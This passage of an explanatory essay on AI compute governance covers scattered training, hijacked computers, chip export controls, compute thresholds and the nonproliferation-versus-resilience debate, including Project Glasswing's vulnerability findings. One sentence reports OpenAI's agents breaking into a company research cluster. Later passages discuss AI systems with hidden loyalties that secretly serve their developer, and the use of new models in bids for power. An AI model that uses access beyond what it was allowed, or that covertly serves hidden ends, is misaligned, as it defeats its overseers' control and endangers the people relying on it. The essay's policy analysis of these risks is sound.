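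The leading companies do train single models across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. But they use a few huge sites, which are easy to find, joined by very fast connections that the companies own or lease.

Prime Intellect and Templar worked in public and invited others to contribute computing power, so their success doesn't show that anyone could do the same in secret. Scattering the chips also doesn't reduce the number that somebody has to buy. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip could still be effective, although it predicts that the spread of scattered training will weaken inspections. Sastry and colleagues warned that large runs might become harder to detect if scattered training became practical. Scattered runs would have to grow about a thousandfold to undermine their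 argument about frontier models, but only about tenfold to produce a model like Kimi K2.5.

### Hijacked computers

Instead of buying chips, a criminal could try to take over other people's computers. Criminals already do this on a large scale. The US Department of Justice said in 2024 that 911 S5, probably the largest network of hijacked computers ever found, had included more than 19 million internet addresses.

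Ordinary computers are badly suited to training large models. Even if each one did a trillion useful operations a second, which is generous for a typical home computer, matching 145,000 H100s would take 58 million of them, three times the number of addresses in 911 S5. A home computer also has perhaps a thousandth of the memory needed to train a trillion-weight model, its connection is slow, and its owner switches it off at night. Hijackers have mostly used such machines to send spam, hide other crimes or mine cryptocurrency, because these tasks don't require the computers to exchange much data with one another.

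Hijacking a data centre would solve these problems, but its owner would soon notice. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour each, 145,000 chips rent for about $9.5 million a day, and their rightful users would complain within minutes if the chips stopped working. Sastry and colleagues add that owners can watch for unusual use of energy and computing power, and can expel any intruder they find. OpenAI's agents broke into one of the company's research clusters in July 2026, so a brief intrusion is possible, but a frontier training run takes months.

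Running a stolen or downloaded model on hijacked computers would be easier to hide than training one. At the same price, the 40 H100s that Kimi K3 needs cost only about $110 an hour, which a careless company with a large cloud bill might overlook for some time. Hijacking could therefore help someone use a model they already have, but it would help hardly anyone who has to train one.

### The rules in late 2026

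American export controls are the only major rules that directly limit who can get the chips, and they have changed repeatedly. The government tightened them in October 2023 and again in April 2025, when it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It lifted that restriction three months later.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200 chip. The same day, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a US-based group accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. The Commerce Department has since said that shipments of advanced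 chips to five countries would require licences, except for businesses headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

These controls target rival states. They make it harder for sanctioned governments such as North Korea's to get chips, but a malicious group in the United States or an allied country can buy them without a licence.

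Checks on cloud customers could detect such a group, because most AI developers rent their chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. The proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule. Cloud companies must still refuse sanctioned customers, and they have commercial reasons to check who is paying. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't enforce its existing policies without customer checks.

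Location verification would let the owner of a chip prove roughly where it is. CNAS has proposed that the government require foreign buyers to provide this proof regularly as a condition of their licences. The Chip Security Act would make some form of location verification compulsory, but it was still a bill in spring 2026. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* predicted that the industry would resist because of the cost and complexity. Nvidia has developed optional software for this. A compulsory system would help the authorities trace smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show what anybody was using them for.

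Legal compute thresholds apply to models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A California law in force since January 2026 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

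| Rule | Status | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on chips | In force, looser towards China since December 2025 | Exporters, and buyers in restricted countries |
| US identity checks on cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never final | Would reach foreign customers of American cloud companies |
| US chip location verification | A bill in spring 2026 | Would reach buyers of exported chips |
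| EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | In force since August 2025 | Developers who offer a model in the EU |
| California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, mainly large companies |
| US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Nobody |

Someone who secretly trains a model for their own use has no reason to notify the European Commission, and the EU's law exempts systems that are only for military or national security purposes. Thresholds can still indirectly reduce the danger from malicious people by making honest companies guard models that others might steal or misuse. But Kimi K2.5 would fall below even the European threshold.

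Some proposed treaties would set much lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would also require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The cluster rule would cover anyone who runs a model the size of Kimi K3.

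Enforcing such a limit would be difficult. About 290 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and they would draw less than half a megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect. Inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants, and they would first have to find out who owns the roughly one million untraced chips.

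## Restricting access or building defences

Limits on compute can delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities but probably can't prevent it permanently, because training gets cheaper, developers publish their models, and smugglers move chips past export controls. People who accept this disagree about what to do. Some want governments to restrict access for as long as they can (nonproliferation). Others want society to get better at withstanding attacks (resilience), or want to use the delay to give defenders each new capability first.

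### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They think controls on uranium, chemical ingredients and dangerous organisms have helped make catastrophes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare, and that controls on chips could do the same for AI.

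The comparison depends on the claim that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of uranium affects the power of a bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 per cent between models' training compute and their test results. But there are large exceptions, such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched Grok 4 with far less compute.

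Under their plan, anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that named the buyer, and buyers would have to report resales. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the records said, with help from cameras that reveal tampering. Owners would also have to prove that they had destroyed old chips rather than selling them. Developers would guard their model weights more closely and check customers' identities before giving, say, a virologist access to sensitive answers.

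The plan targets terrorist groups and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies could not plausibly keep their weights from a superpower's spies without crippling themselves, partly because many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They worry more about published weights and propose an international agreement not to publish any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They rely on deterrence to restrain the superpowers, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI.

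They also argue that enemies can cooperate on such controls out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical material. China's draft export controls of October 2026 give this argument some support, because the ministry that proposed them warned about AI reaching malicious groups outside government.

### Where the comparison fails

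The amount of compute needed for a given capability keeps shrinking. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank in the same way. At first, inspectors would only have to watch enrichment plants and large stockpiles. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

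If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a result that takes 145,000 H100s at first, like Grok 4's, will take about 600 after five years and two or three after ten. At the same rate, a requirement for 25 kilograms of uranium would fall to about 100 grams after five years and less than half a gram after ten.

Chips also have many more ordinary uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them can block legitimate work. Anderljung and Hazell call this kind of problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Restrictions that act close to the source, such as limits on hardware, tend to block more legitimate work than measures aimed at a particular harm. A rule covering groups of 145,000 chips would affect only the largest companies and a few governments, while one covering groups of 600 would affect universities and many ordinary businesses.

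Chip controls do even less about models that already exist, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise. They compare a published model to a published "cookbook" for biological weapons, since neither can be withdrawn. Their plan therefore depends on every capable developer in every country keeping dangerous weights private.

Chips may be easier to control than uranium in one respect, because manufacturers can make them report their location. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working in forbidden countries, or that need regular permission to keep running. They expect these features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though not to be perfect. Toner is pessimistic about using them against terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

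The uranium comparison therefore holds best for the largest training runs, which still take enormous numbers of chips in one place, and least for someone who only needs a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to make a known virus.

### Defending against the attack itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that the methods for building capable models are widely known, that rich organisations and states can easily afford the training, and that malicious people can ignore licences. As capabilities became cheaper, governments would have to take increasingly harsh measures to contain them.

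Narayanan and Kapoor also consider nonproliferation brittle. A government that relies on keeping a model secret may have no other protection ready if somebody leaks the weights. They prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

They explain why defences should be "downstream" of the model using the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a salesman or a thief. If the model refuses every such request, honest customers lose a useful service, and if it agrees, it sometimes helps criminals. Email filters and secure browsers stop many phishing attacks, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Similarly, a company that makes DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, whether the customer got the idea from an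 AI system or a textbook.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software many unusual inputs. They write that fuzzers have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and have been free for anyone to use. Defenders adopted them, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet's early years were still painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites and search engines.

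The precedent is less reassuring for attacks that kill people. A company can learn from an attack on its website and rebuild it within days, but defences developed only after an engineered pandemic would come too late for its victims. Anderljung and Hazell also prefer measures aimed at the harm itself where those work. They think restrictions on capabilities become justified when the possible harm is severe, other measures are not enough, and dangerous uses can be restricted without blocking many other uses.

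Resilience also requires many people to act. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little to help them. They suspect that restrictions appeal to politicians because a president can impose limits on a few AI companies without waiting for Congress, the states and thousands of hospitals to act.

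The disagreement is narrower than the labels suggest. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to the best models might help in the short run, and call export controls on chips a modest measure. But they believe that closed models are at most a few months ahead of the models anyone can get, and that the urgent task is therefore to prepare for wide access.

### Stronger AI against weaker AI

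One reason for optimism is that most people don't want a catastrophe, and they will probably have better AI systems than the malicious few. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could use their models to build defences against the weaker models that others will have later. Toner has heard people suggest using a GPT-6-level model to defend against attacks by a GPT-5-level one. She expects this to work to some extent in some cases.

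A stronger model helps defenders only to the extent that they fix the flaws it finds. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The attackers' model can find 40 of them, and the defenders' stronger model can find 80, including all of the attackers' 40. If the defenders fix all 80, the attackers' model will find nothing. But if they fix only half of the 80, chosen at random, about 20 of the attackers' 40 will remain, and the attackers may need only one.

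Defenders can also examine their own systems from the inside and fix flaws before they release a product, while attackers often have to work from outside. But defenders have to protect everything, and the owners of vulnerable systems often don't have the best models.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people see a dangerous capability coming and when it spreads widely. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen this buffer, such as delaying the release of open models, if people use the time to prepare. The first large test of this idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according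 to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's report on the programme of the same name, states that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

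Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers were so busy that they asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The count for open-source software had barely improved by November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public data by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. The table gives Garrity's main figures, which cover both minor and serious flaws.

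| Findings by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings that Anthropic claimed | 37,966 |
| Findings in its public register | 7,349 |
| Those left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Flaws marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4 per cent of the 5,276 reports were marked as fixed, and maintainers had added 15 of those fixes since September. Many of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no security flaw. He had confirmed only six, all minor.

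These figures probably understate the programme's results. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws, so the 217 can't include all of the partners' work on their own products. Anthropic also says that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In May, it could also say that most maintainers were still within the 90 days customarily allowed for repairs before a flaw is made public, but by November that no longer explained the delay in fixing the flaws reported earliest.

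Fixing flaws seems to depend less on the model than on who is responsible for the software. Anthropic reports that business customers who checked their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and could change the code themselves.

Fixes also endanger people who install them late. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, told TechTarget that every fix gives attackers a "complete blueprint" for exploiting the flaw. The Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 later showed how cheaply a downloadable model can use a fix in this way. In April the Alliance had warned that attackers would gain more than defenders in the near term, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

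That prediction is hard to check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic, only two of which attackers were known to have used. Defenders may have fixed the important ones in time, or attackers may have had easier methods, in which case the programme prevented little.

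### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's partners had the only model of this kind for a few weeks at most. On 30 April the UK's AISI said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten, and no earlier model had succeeded. Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

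Ten attempts are too few to show a real difference between two successes and three, and the partners may have kept more of their lead than these results suggest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a later test in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. However, the first simulated network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes, so neither model's score shows how it would do against a well-defended company.

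OpenAI could still control who used GPT-5.5, but it could not have done so if the model were downloadable. If the lag reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have been due in October or early November, around the time of Garrity's count.

A browser company can fix hundreds of flaws and send the repairs to its users in seven months, but many power and water systems need far longer. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such systems can go without repairs for years or even decades, because the operators can't interrupt the service or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but wider access can't speed up repairs where an operator has no way to install them.

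### Why biology is harder

A software company can write one fix and send it to every customer within hours. A vaccine takes longer to reach people, even if an AI system designs it immediately. Suppose doctors notice a new virus after 1,000 infections and the number doubles every four days. Infections would reach a billion in about 80 days. If AI cut the design of a vaccine from two months to one day, but production and delivery took another six months, most doses would arrive too late. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but they can still spread faster than a vaccination campaign.

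Because of dangers like this, Pilz and colleagues advise governments to watch for capabilities that heavily favour attackers and to prepare ways of restricting them early.

A head start can still help if governments use it for measures that work against many diseases. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing treatments such as antivirals that work against many viruses. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Most of these measures need money, buildings and staff more than the newest model, and they would also help against natural pandemics. But governments knew about natural pandemics long before AI and still spent too little on preventing them, as Kapoor and Narayanan complain.

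Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that technology should spread widely if it favours defenders and be restricted if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, with everything in between open to debate. Their rule would allow a tool that finds flaws in web browsers, but not an AI virologist.

The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the same model may be good at both tasks. A developer that rents out access to one can give programmers one set of abilities and approved biologists another. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone gets both sets, unless it managed to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model during training.

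### The cost of having fewer holders

Restricting access to AI means fewer outsiders could use it to do harm, but it gives more power to each company, government and insider that keeps access. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension inescapable. They think controlling a superintelligence might require central authority over AI, while protecting people from others who use AI for their own ends requires spreading power more widely.

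They also expect concentration to create technical weaknesses. If most products use the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the few companies that build the best models could study them in depth, so outsiders would find it harder to notice a fault or a hidden loyalty.

Project Glasswing gave Anthropic, a private company, some of this power. Anthropic decided which organisations would get the strongest available protection first, and a school or small hospital outside the programme had to wait for others to fix the software it used. This power is minor compared with commanding an army of AI systems, but it came from the same exclusive access.

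Restricting access makes the world safer only if it removes more risk from outsiders than it adds from those who keep access. Suppose that 1,000 outsiders each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that ten companies and governments each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of seizing power. Each group adds about 1 per cent to the yearly risk, for a total of about 2 per cent. Removing the outsiders' access would halve the total if nothing else changed. But if it also doubled the chance that each company or government would seize power, because nobody else had systems good enough to resist, the total would stay at about 2 per cent, and any larger increase would make restriction harmful.

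Nobody knows the real numbers, so people's views of restriction depend mostly on whom they fear. Amodei worries about a loner releasing a plague, which is a reason to limit access. Limiting access also raises the question of who keeps it, which matters if, like Davidson, you fear a plotter with an obedient army. Yudkowsky and Soares think any builder of a superintelligence would lose control of it, so they have more reason to care how many builders there are than how power is shared among them.

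The table compares how the three approaches would deal with each danger.

| Approach | Protection against malicious outsiders | Protection against the companies and governments with the best systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Outsiders can't get the chips, weights or answers they need. | Rival states threaten to sabotage any attempt at domination. |
| Resilience | Attacks do less damage, even if many people have capable models. | Competitors, researchers and regulators have capable models and some power of their own. |
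| Giving defenders a head start | Defenders prepare before outsiders get the capability. | Exclusive access to each capability lasts only months. |

Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger of concentration seriously, and they oppose a single government project to build superintelligence because they think rivals would attack it. But the threat of sabotage mainly protects states from one another. It gives much less protection to citizens whose own government uses AI against them, or to a country whose army has bought systems that secretly serve their developer.

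Resilience deals with this danger most directly, but it requires giving more people capable models, including some who would misuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting them cautiously and being ready to change course, although nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

Giving defenders a head start is a compromise that restricts each capability only temporarily. However, the leading companies get to use every new capability first, so they stay ahead, though each lead is short. A few months might be enough for someone inside one of them to use a new model in a bid for power while no outside defender had anything as strong.
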